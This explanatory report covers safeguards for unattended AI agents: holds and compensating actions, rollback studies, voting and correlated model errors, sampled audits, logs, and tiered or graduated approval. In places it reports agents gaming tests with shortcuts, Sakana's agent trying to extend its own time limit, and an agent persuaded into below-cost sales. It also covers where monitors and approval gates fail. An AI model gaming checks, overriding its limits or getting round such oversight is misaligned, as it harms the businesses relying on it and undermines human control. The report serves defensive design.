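| Compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Restore a saved state and retry | 200 |
| Hold until commit | 0 |
| Hold until commit, with email wrongly labeled | 300 |

In a matching test, all the methods delivered the 500 valid emails, so holding messages didn't block the ones customers needed. The software holds an action only if its tool is labeled irreversible, so the protection depends heavily on someone labeling each tool correctly, as the last row shows.

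An outbox doesn't work for an email if the agent needs the reply. If the agent has to ask a customer which of two addresses is right, it should ask before it starts changing records. Tasks with two irreversible actions are also a problem, because if the software releases one bank transfer and a second one fails, it can't take back the first. In that case, Mohammadi and colleagues' system can only stop and report which actions went through.

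Holding an action for a fixed time gives people a chance to notice an error, if the delay is long enough. Suppose people notice half of the undiscovered mistakes each day. They would then catch about 0.2% of them during a five-minute delay, and 99% if deleted records were kept for seven days. A long delay is easy to accept for deletions, because the user rarely needs them to be final at once. It is harder to accept for refunds, because customers are waiting for their money.

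### Compensating actions

When software can't undo an action, it may be able to take another action that compensates for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this idea for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They divided a long transaction into shorter ones, T₁, T₂, T₃, and paired each with a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂, C₃. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes. If T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁, working backwards through the completed steps.

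Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then tries to book a car. If no car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Undoing completed steps this way is called compensation, and it doesn't always restore the original state, since the customer may owe the hotel a cancellation fee. Compensation can also fail, for instance when a shop tries to recover a refund from a closed account, and a person then has to deal with what is left.

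Compensation requires an accurate record of what happened. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out, and stores each step's inputs, outputs and context. The software can then, for example, cancel the right booking many steps later, even if the agent that made it is no longer running.

The 400 invalid emails in the table came from a system that relied on compensation, which in this case would have to be an apology. Compensation works much better for bookings and purchases, where the other party already has a procedure for cancelling. For the refund agent, this means holding a large payment until the checks are complete rather than relying on recovering it.

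### How well agents recover

After a saved state is restored, the agent still has to finish the task, and it may make the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its run. It restores the project files and the text the model had read by then, and adds the agent's notes on what went wrong.

They tested this on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. Each task had a hidden checklist, and after every submission the agent learned the first requirement it had failed. A run ended in failure if the same requirement came up five times in a row. The researchers also removed each part of the system in turn:

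| What the agent could go back to | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it kept working forward | 62.2% |
| Earlier files and earlier text, with notes | 87.8% |
| Earlier text, with notes, but not earlier files | 43.9% |
| Earlier files, with notes, but not earlier text | 65.9% |
| Earlier files and earlier text, without notes | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. An agent that returns to earlier text without restoring the files it changed is wrong about the state of the project, and an agent that rewinds without notes is more likely to repeat its mistake.

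One task shows why going back can be better than repairing the damage. The agent ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six deliberately faulty test files. One version of the agent continued from there and tried to recreate the files, but their contents didn't match the originals. A second version started again from the beginning each time, which restored the files but discarded its finished repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. A third version rewound to just before the bad command, kept the repairs and completed the task.

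These tasks favor rewinding to some extent, because Zhuang and colleagues built them around ordinary operations that can't easily be reversed, and the agent could tell from reliable feedback when it was stuck. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, rewinding raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%. In a separate test, the agent retried 50 failed runs from the same point. It completed 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without.

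An agent may not detect its own mistakes, so Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, have a model review each run regularly, and sooner when the run looks doubtful. To roll back, the model looks for the latest saved state that does not contain the cause of the failure, which preserves as much good work as possible. It also separates lessons that still apply, such as "this setting overwrites files", from facts the rollback has made false, such as "the catalog is finished". The method improved average success by at most 6.57 percentage points.

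Mohammadi and colleagues tested how agents handle tool failures by giving them 30 customer service tasks and making 30% of tool calls fail, far more than a company would normally see. Their system completed 17 tasks without leaving duplicate or unfinished actions behind, while the other 13 were incomplete or needed cleaning up. Restoring a saved state and replaying the work completed 16, too small a difference to show which method is better. The other methods completed two at most.

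*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and stored state, found that only 27 of 435 works dealt with rollback and that none measured recovery. It proposes corrupting an agent's data to measure how often the system recovers, how much it loses and what resources the recovery takes. A company could do the same with its own agent in a test environment.

### What these protections cost

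How much time this adds depends mostly on how the software saves the state. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a simple system that copies the whole project folder before a risky command. It recovered from all 20 failures the researchers caused, but installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, an increase of 39%, although the paper reports 14.5%. In Chen and colleagues' more elaborate system, managing transactions took 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding time spent waiting for approvals.

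Their system didn't measurably reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks. The agent completed 90.0% of a set of τ-bench tasks with the system and 87.5% without it, and completed all of the Terminal-Bench tasks either way. The system also stopped the harmful action in all 45 workflows built to contain one, while simulated versions of existing defenses stopped 14. The researchers designed both the workflows and the system, so other hazards might get past it. The system can't undo what happens inside a tool it doesn't support, so it blocks some of those tools, which makes the agent less useful to a company that depends on them.

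Someone also has to configure these protections. In Mohammadi and colleagues' system, each tool needs about 17 lines of code to describe what it affects and whether software can reverse it. Two other methods that also held back every invalid email needed 30 and 50 lines. The work grows from small to considerable as an agent goes from five tools to 200, and a mistake can remove the protection. In one test, descriptions that left out some of the data a tool affects led to 66 violations in 200 trials. Narrow credentials take similar effort, and a busy engineer may remove the limit by giving the agent a broad role if it keeps stopping for lack of access.

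Undo may also make people less careful. A shop that can recover 80% of the loss from each mistake still ends up worse off if its agent makes more than five times as many mistakes. A clerk who knows she can reverse a merge may stop checking the list of differences, so nobody finds the father and son. None of these experiments measured whether people behave this way.

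## Testing, voting and auditing when no one is watching

A shop can undo a mistake only after finding it, and nobody is watching an agent that works overnight. Software can stop an error before it takes effect by testing the agent's results, or by taking the majority answer from several attempts at the same step. People can also inspect a sample of finished runs, which is too late to prevent mistakes in those runs but can keep the agent from repeating them.

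### Tests that software can run

An executable test is a program that checks an output and reports whether it passes. A coding agent asked to fix a bug can write a test that reproduces the bug, then change the code until that test and all the older ones pass. Each attempt is quick to check, and the result doesn't depend on how the agent judges its own work.

Unattended agents are well suited to tasks with a test like this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who leave agents running overnight to improve their driving software's evaluation scores. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. Another Nuro team uses an agent to reduce the memory a program needs, which software can measure directly. The article doesn't report how often such runs fail, and its publisher,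 Anthropic, sells the agent.

Many other tasks have only a partial test, or none:

| Task | Cheap test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | Run the old tests and one that reproduces the bug | Behavior that no test covers |
| Reduce a program's memory use | Measure the memory | A feature the agent removed to save memory |
| Move customer records | Compare counts and totals | Two customers' addresses swapped |
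| Pay a refund | Compare the amount with the order | Whether the customer's claim is true |
| Answer a complaint | None | Whether the answer is correct and fair |
| Shortlist job applicants | None | Whether a better applicant was left out |

Passing a test means less when the work is hard. Suppose a set of tests catches 80% of wrong changes and never rejects a right one. If the agent gets 90 of 100 routine changes right, 92 pass, and 2 of those (about 2%) are wrong. If it gets only 50 of 100 harder changes right, 60 pass, and 10 of those (about 17%) are wrong. A company that trusts its tests on routine fixes should therefore trust them less on a difficult redesign.

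An agent can also pass a test without doing the job properly, as did the agent that measured one fruit fly instead of the whole group. A test that compared the average for each fly would have exposed the shortcut. Agents may also try to change the test, as Sakana's research agent tried to extend its own time limit, so the harness should run the tests from a copy that the agent can't edit.

### Checking records and recomputing results

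A source of record is the system whose data a company treats as correct, such as its payment provider's ledger. After each refund, the harness can look up the amount and the account paid in the ledger and compare them with the order. This catches refunds the agent reported but never made, and refunds it made twice. The harness has to query the ledger directly because the agent's summary could contain the same error. But if the order lists the wrong price, a refund can match it and still be wrong.

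Independent recomputation means working out the answer again from the original data, without seeing the first answer. A short program could recalculate a day's 200 refunds and list any that differ from the original figure by more than a cent. If the calculation is too irregular for a program, a second agent can do it. A difference shows that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one.

Recomputing by the same method can repeat the same mistake. For example, a second agent that moved the fruit-fly data between Python and MATLAB as the first did would also shift every label by one video frame. Checking a few labels against the video would be more useful than having a third agent repeat the calculation.

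### What voting can do

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong. Over 1,000 steps, it is almost certain to make at least one error. The harness could instead make three independent attempts at each step and use the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps then falls to about 26%. (This assumes that two wrong attempts always give the same wrong answer. If they differ, there is no majority, and the harness can try again.)

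Now suppose that one fifth of the errors are shared, meaning that all the attempts make them together. These occur in 0.2% of steps, and no vote among those attempts can correct them:

| Attempts per step | Shared errors | Error rate per step | At least one error in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not applicable | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | None | 0.03% | 26% |
| 5 | None | 0.001% | 1% |
| 3 | One fifth | 0.22% | 89% |
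| 5 | One fifth | 0.20% | 87% |

Two extra attempts almost eliminate independent errors but hardly affect shared ones.

A majority vote isn't always the best rule. Suppose each of three independent reviewers approves 10% of bad refunds and 95% of good ones. A majority vote would approve 2.8% of the bad refunds and 99.3% of the good ones. Requiring all three to approve would let through only 0.1% of the bad refunds, but also only 86% of the good ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 language models to choose how many approvals to require, given the cost of each kind of mistake and the tendency of models to fail on the same cases.

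The attempts also mustn't have side effects. Three refund agents can each propose an amount, but only the harness should issue the refund, and only after the vote.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to make a very long task possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as more were added.

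Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The prompt contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. Since the prompts didn't include the full history of the run, they didn't grow longer as the task went on.

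For each move, the software collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each attempt is right with probability p, and all wrong attempts give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. With an error rate of 0.1%, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, while a lead of three would give 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

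The software also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. When the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong much more often than that.

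The system completed every move correctly. Most moves needed only a few votes, but one took 18, and the researchers found no apparent reason why a few positions were so much harder. Voting can fail on one such position even when the average error rate is tiny.

The result shows that voting can make a model with a small error rate very reliable over a long run, but the puzzle has advantages that office work often lacks. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one correct answer that fitted in a short prompt, and the software could compare votes exactly. In a refund case, the agent may have to find the relevant policy before it knows what the steps are, and two good replies to a customer can use different words. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important problems may not divide into small enough steps. They also tested a version in which agents divided the task themselves.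 It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error, but these problems also have a single correct answer.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using more accurate models may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by voting.

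That 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of all errors that models have in common. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems and the same 7.9% of a set of programming tasks. No method that picks one of the models' answers can succeed on those questions. The mathematics figure comes from 17 problems out of 330, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. Mistakes in the answer key could also account for some of the 17, because a wrong key marks correct answers as wrong.

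Researchers often summarize shared errors as an average correlation between pairs of models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated attempts are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. This is a useful warning, but it can still be too optimistic. Chen proves that the average correlation doesn't determine how often all the models fail together, and on the mathematics problems this happened about 2.5 times as often as a standard calculation from the correlations predicted.

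Voting can also do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct models were often outvoted. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best one on tasks with checkable answers. A company should therefore compare a vote with its best single model before paying to run several.

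Varying the instructions doesn't reliably fix this either. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each attempt to make errors less alike. *Model Capability Dominates* tested a similar method on competition mathematics, giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy, and found that it didn't help.

People share errors too. Knight and Leveson found that programs people wrote separately to the same specification often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats that experiment with AI agents and finds that voting among their programs improves reliability over a single program on average. Voting can therefore be worthwhile despite shared errors, but a company shouldn't calculate its benefit as if the agents' errors were independent. Where a test or a source of record exists, it is usually a better safeguard than another vote because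 it adds information from outside the models.

### Inspecting a sample of finished runs

Some errors will pass every automatic check, so people also need to inspect finished work. Suppose 1% of runs are faulty, the shop inspects a random 5% of runs, and its inspectors catch 80% of the faults they look at. The chance that any given run leads to a detection is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0004

The first detection therefore comes after 2,500 runs on average, or 25 days at 100 runs a day. By then, the agent has completed about 25 faulty runs. There is still a 37% chance that the shop will have found nothing after 2,500 runs. It would need about 7,500 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

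Inspecting riskier runs more often speeds up detection. Suppose payments to new accounts make up 10% of runs but contain 60% of the faults. If the shop uses 80% of its inspections on these payments and the rest on other runs, it detects the first fault after about 510 runs on average, without doing more inspections. It should keep inspecting some of the other runs at random, because its idea of which runs are risky may be wrong.

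Random inspections also let the shop estimate how many faults it has missed. If inspectors find 4 faults in 500 randomly chosen runs, the observed rate is 0.8%. If they catch 80% of planted errors, the true rate is probably nearer 1%. With so few faults, though, this is only a rough estimate.

Sampling works best against mistakes that recur, such as an agent applying last year's refund policy. It offers little protection against a single disaster, because the shop in this example has only a 4% chance of detecting any particular faulty run, and would detect it only after the damage was done.

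### What a log must record

Suppose an inspector finds a $480 refund for a chair that the policy excludes. The log shows the payment and the agent's note, "Refund approved under policy". The agent might have misread the policy, received an old version or never opened it, and each of these needs a different fix. The log should contain enough to tell them apart:

| What to record | What it settles in this case |
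|---|---|
| The user's exact request and any later instructions | Whether someone asked for an exception |
| The versions of the model, its instructions and the harness | Whether the fault began with an update |
| The text the model received at each step, including document versions | Whether it had the current policy |
| Every tool call, with its arguments, result and time | What the agent looked up and paid |
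| Each check, its version and its result | Why nothing stopped the payment |
| Who approved the action, and exactly what they saw | Whether the clerk approved $480 or an earlier amount |
| The payment number, and the record before and after | What the shop has to correct |

The third row matters in cases like Summer Yue's, where compaction removed her instruction to wait. A log of the original conversation would show her instruction, but not that it was no longer in the model's context.

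An approval must identify both the person who gave it and the exact version it covers. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a financial technology startup, discusses the gap between the account that carries out a change and the person who decides on it. If an agent works through an engineer's account, a log that lists only the account name can't show which of them acted. GitHub, where many companies keep their code, records the approved version. It can also cancel an approval when the code changes, but only if the project has turned on that protection.

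The agent's own explanation can't replace these records. Passi and Singh warn that when a model explains its steps afterwards, the account may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They also note that the records are often scattered across plans, tool calls and stored memory. Giving every entry from the same run a shared number would let an inspector put them back in order. The agent should be able to add to the log but not edit it, and the log should leave out passwords, since many people may need to read it.

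The cause of a failure can be hard to find even with a complete log. In ReplayRCA, models given the whole record of a failed run often couldn't find a correction that worked.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

Agents can produce work faster than people can inspect it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (Merging a pull request adds the proposed change to the shared code.) The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

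The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The review process changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

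The total amount of human review didn't fall. For every 1,000 pull requests before the change, about 390 received a written comment from a reviewer and 110 received no human review. Afterwards there were about 3,100 pull requests, of which about 650 received a comment and 990 had no human review. People were commenting on more changes than before, but roughly nine times as many changes went through without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. (A silent approval may follow a careful reading, so the lack of a comment doesn't prove inattention.)

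He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because neither measure counts security holes, service failures or code that has become harder to maintain. With fewer people reading the code, some defects may also take longer to find. The study covers a single company, which gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools.

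Reviewing AI-written code can also take longer. After the goal was set, AI-written pull requests at this company took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author, though the number of review rounds didn't differ. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

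### Code merged without a human review

Public projects also merge many agent-written changes without a recorded human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 such changes merged in May and early June 2026, in projects that belonged to organizations or had at least 10 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). No human other than the author had reviewed 44.3% of them. The share with a human review varied by agent, from 87.5% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code. The sample is small and excludes private projects, and it doesn't show whether the person who ran the agent read the code before submitting it.

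A review rate that includes automated reviews can hide how little reviewing people do. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, but only automated agents took part in 58% of those reviewed. About 30% of all the agent-written pull requests therefore had any human review on record. About a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than remarks on the code.

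Other projects are much stricter. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that in five repositories, 89% of agent-written pull requests received a review or comment from another account. Only 12% of the agent-written pull requests that no third party approved were merged, compared with 61% of unapproved human-written ones, usually by their own authors. Projects' rules therefore seem to matter as much as who or what wrote the code.

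Many projects also appear to choose what to review by the type of change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 25% of agents' bug fixes had no review, compared with 41% of changes that reorganize code and 69% of changes to tests. Leaving test changes unreviewed saves time, and a faulty test doesn't usually break the product by itself. But a company that relies on those tests to check its agents overnight has good reason to review test changes first, because one weakened test can let through every later error it should have caught.

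## Choosing safeguards for a particular agent

People can't read everything an agent produces, so a company has to decide which actions a person checks and which get only a test, a limit or an automated reviewer. In principle, the choice depends on the expected loss from each kind of action. But a company with a new agent has little data on the agent's errors, so it needs a rougher way to sort actions.

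### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

Partnership on AI offers a method for deciding how much real-time failure detection an agent needs. Such detection is automated monitoring that flags anomalies as the agent works, then halts the run or escalates to a person. How much an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether they are reversible, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design allows it to do. Stakes are high if the agent can see sensitive financial data, make statements that create legal liability or alter critical code, and low if it schedules meetings or summarizes documents.

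The table applies these factors to a research assistant whose user reads everything it writes, a coding agent that an engineer leaves running overnight, and the refund agent:

| | Research assistant | Overnight coding agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Low for summaries, higher if someone acts on a figure | High if it can alter critical code | High, since it sees personal data and pays out money |
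| Reversibility | Drafts are easy to correct | Good in a test environment, poor on live data | Poor once the money has gone |
| Affordances | Searches widely but changes nothing | Chooses and combines many tools | Uses a few fixed tools |

A check on a serious action can come afterwards if the action is reversible and someone can restore the data, but it has to come first if the action is irreversible. When an agent can take many kinds of action, harm is more likely to come from a combination of steps, which a check on single actions can miss.

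Partnership on AI therefore recommends controls before actions, during execution and across steps. For the refund agent, these could be a limit on each payment, a check against the order as the agent prepares the refund, and a running total that would reveal a hundred refunds of $499. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Its tables are illustrative and set no thresholds, so two companies could use the method and choose different safeguards for the same agent.

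### Three tiers of approval

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of guidance for companies that build agents, is more specific. It sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Which actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent goes ahead |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent goes ahead and the operator knows about it |
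| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person's explicit approval |

Software enforces the tiers at a gateway between the agent and its tools. An automated check first blocks actions that break company policy, so reviewers mainly see ambiguous cases. Each approval request contains the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the run. If the reviewer is away, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

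AWS argues that uniform oversight either slows routine work or lets serious actions through. Suppose the refund shop pays 100 refunds a day, of which 85 average $40, 12 average $250 and 3 average $800, and 1% of each group are wrong. A clerk catches 8 in 10 of the errors in the refunds she checks, and each check costs $0.50. Checking every refund costs $50 a day and prevents about $70 in losses. Checking only the 15 larger ones costs $7.50, prevents about $43 and gives her time to look at each one properly. The shop's net saving rises from about $20 to about $36 a day.

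The tiers have weaknesses, though. A notification can't stop an action unless the harness delays it long enough for someone to cancel it. The agent's reasoning can persuade a reviewer to accept a bad action, which is why Anthropic hides that reasoning from its automated reviewer. Approval offers little protection if people approve most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did. An agent with broad credentials may be able to bypass the gateway.

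### A research assistant, a coding agent and a refund agent

Nearly everything the research assistant does belongs in the autonomous tier, because searching and drafting change nothing else. The user is its main safeguard, but reading drafts carefully may not be enough to catch errors. Passi and Singh report an answer described as "numerically right but methodologically wrong", in which an agent had used one fruit fly to represent a whole group. The user needs an easy way to trace a figure back to the steps that produced it, and a short program that recalculates the most important figures would help. If the assistant can also email colleagues or edit a shared dataset, those actions need their own safeguards, even if the user still reads every draft.

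Passi and Singh also point out that an agent often finishes only part of a task. If it completes 80%, the user has to work out whether the other 20% is ordinary cleanup or a sign that the agent misunderstood something earlier.

The notify tier is a problem for the overnight coding agent because nobody is awake to notify. Before going home, the engineer has to decide which medium-risk actions can go ahead unattended and which must wait until morning. Editing a separate copy of the project can go ahead, while changing a shared server can wait. The main safeguard is containment, so the agent should have no access to production. Tests and an automated reviewer provide a backup overnight, and a person reviews the changes before merging them. A fault that no test covers can still get through, especially if that person has a long queue of changes to review.

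The refund agent needs hard limits in the payment software on each refund and on the daily total. The shop can also hold payments briefly, check them against its records, and have a clerk approve large refunds and payments to new accounts. Bautzer reports in *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* that many retail banking customers accept a similar arrangement. In a survey of 46,000, 72% of those who used AI would let a bank's agent carry out one financial task, but they would cap autonomous approvals at $500. That cap reflects what customers are comfortable with, so a shop still has to set its limit based on its own losses.

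Even with limits, customers may talk the agent into paying. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude gave employees steep discounts when they asked, repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, and lost money. Only a limit on the total would have contained losses like these.

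| Agent | Main safeguard | Backup | Remaining error | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | The user checks the work before relying on it | Read-only access and recalculated figures | A plausible result from a wrong method | The user for relying on it, and the builder if the steps were too hard to inspect |
| Overnight coding agent | A separate copy of the project, with no access to production | Tests, an automated reviewer and review before merging | A fault that no test covers | The company for access and review time, and the engineer for what she had a fair chance to catch |
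| Refund agent | Caps in the payment software | Record checks, a short hold and approval of large refunds | A false claim, or a small error repeated within the cap | The shop, which chose the limits |

The last column assigns responsibility according to who could have prevented the error. Legal liability may fall differently.

### What human review costs

Human review can cost much more than the model. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that, for a customer service task in banking, human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of an agent's variable running costs. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, make up 20% to 25%. On those figures, halving human review would cut variable costs by about 36%, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by about 11%.

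Two later articles repeat the estimate with more certainty than the original supports. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, presents it as a McKinsey finding. ANI's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* quotes it from a later McKinsey report. The original says that tokens "frequently" account for the smaller share, but both articles leave out "frequently". Because both take the figure from McKinsey, they don't independently confirm it. McKinsey doesn't explain how it measured oversight or how many banks the estimate covers.

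The estimate also leaves out fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, and it doesn't apply to every kind of work. Writing code, for example, uses many more tokens. The balance may be changing in banking too, since Bautzer reports that the same firm warned that token spending could easily reach 20% of banks' total labor costs.

Review can be worth paying for even when it is expensive. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, five to seven agents do the work and two to four teams of people oversee them. The estimated cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. McKinsey expects specialists to review 10% to 20% of runs in this kind of onboarding.

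The later report suggests saving money by checking a sample of outputs instead of all of them. It cautions that for regulated work this is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency. The Business Times article proposes asking what risk each checkpoint is meant to reduce and whether it does. A bank could test this by recording how often reviewers change an action and how many planted errors they catch. Some checkpoints may be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

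### Letting an agent earn autonomy

One way to reduce these costs is graduated autonomy, in which a person approves most of the agent's consequential actions at first and the company relaxes this requirement as the agent proves reliable. Guidance from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 recommends using the agent's performance data to decide when to do this, rather than granting autonomy by default.

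A company then has to decide how many successful runs are enough. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After n runs with no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

This makes small refunds much easier to automate than large ones. Suppose a perfect check costs $0.50, so it stops being worthwhile once the failure rate is below $0.50 divided by the loss:

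| Loss from a wrong refund | Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Refunds of this size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1% | 300 | 100 a day | 3 days |
| $500 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 10 a day | 300 days |
| $5,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 a day | 82 years |

The shop could stop checking $50 refunds within a week, but it will never have enough evidence to stop checking $5,000 ones. A clean record on small refunds doesn't help much, because large refunds may involve different products, policies and fraudsters.

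One failure raises the upper bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n. With one failure in 3,000 runs, the shop can rule out a failure rate above 0.16%, but not a rate above 0.1%.

The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. If clerks catch only a share d of wrong refunds, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). After 3,000 apparently clean runs, the bound is 0.125% if clerks catch 80% of errors, but 0.74% if they catch only 13.6%. Inattentive clerks can therefore make an agent look ready to work without review. The shop should measure the clerks' catch rate with planted errors before relying on the record.

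It should also decide in advance which runs will count. If it waits for any 300 clean runs in a row, an agent that fails 1% of the time will pass after about 1,940 runs on average, which takes less than three weeks at 100 runs a day.

An agent that performs well in one setting may not do so in another. When Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with newer models and better tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, performance in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially. The same system then lost over $1,000 at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. A refund agent could similarly start losing money once customers learn that nobody checks small claims.

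Some companies test agents to standards far below what unattended payments would require. ANI describes a bank that required 80% accuracy and 70% consistency across repeated runs when it evaluated its customer onboarding. These might be reasonable minimums if staff still review the work, but an agent that barely met them would get one case in five wrong.

After relaxing approvals, the shop should keep inspecting a random sample and decide in advance what would lead it to reinstate approvals. For example, after one serious error, a clerk could again review every refund of that type until someone finds the cause.

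### What a model update does to the record

The 3/n bound applies only to the version of the agent that produced the runs. A new model may apply the refund policy differently, and new instructions or tools can change what the agent does. McKinsey says agents in use often need adjusting every couple of days. If a shop handling 100 refunds a day changed its agent that often and restarted its count each time, it would never get past about 200 clean runs, which rule out only failure rates above 1.5%.

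Companies also can't assume that a newer model will respect its limits, so they need to test whether it stays within its permissions as well as whether it completes tasks.

Instead of starting again, the shop can save money by running the new version on 3,000 stored refund requests, without issuing refunds, and comparing its decisions with the old version's. If they differ in 40 cases, a clerk can examine those closely. This comparison reveals new errors but not errors that both versions make, and it can't show how a customer would have answered a question that only the new version asks. The shop should therefore lower the limits and bring back some approvals for the first few weeks. A change to the wording of a confirmation email doesn't need these precautions if it can't affect payments.

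### The dispute over full autonomy

Graduated autonomy can end with nobody approving an agent's actions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues against developing agents with that much autonomy, on the grounds that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. The paper also observes that agent products have followed the research with very little delay, which leaves little time to learn how a new kind of agent fails.

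In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while paid testers refused 13.6%. This suggests that automated checks already work better than ordinary human approval. If the results hold in real use, replacing the automated reviewer with human approval would let more harmful actions through.

Supporters of human control can answer that the experiment didn't test experts with time to examine a few important decisions. An automated reviewer can also make the same mistake wherever companies use it. Auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions in the independent test of ambiguous requests. Isolation can fail too, as it did in the breaches of July 2026.

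Supporters of automated checks can reply that careful experts can't review hundreds of actions an hour. Many users already turn off approval prompts or write rules that bypass them, so without an automated reviewer there is often no effective check. Companies can still save experts' time for the few decisions that need it.

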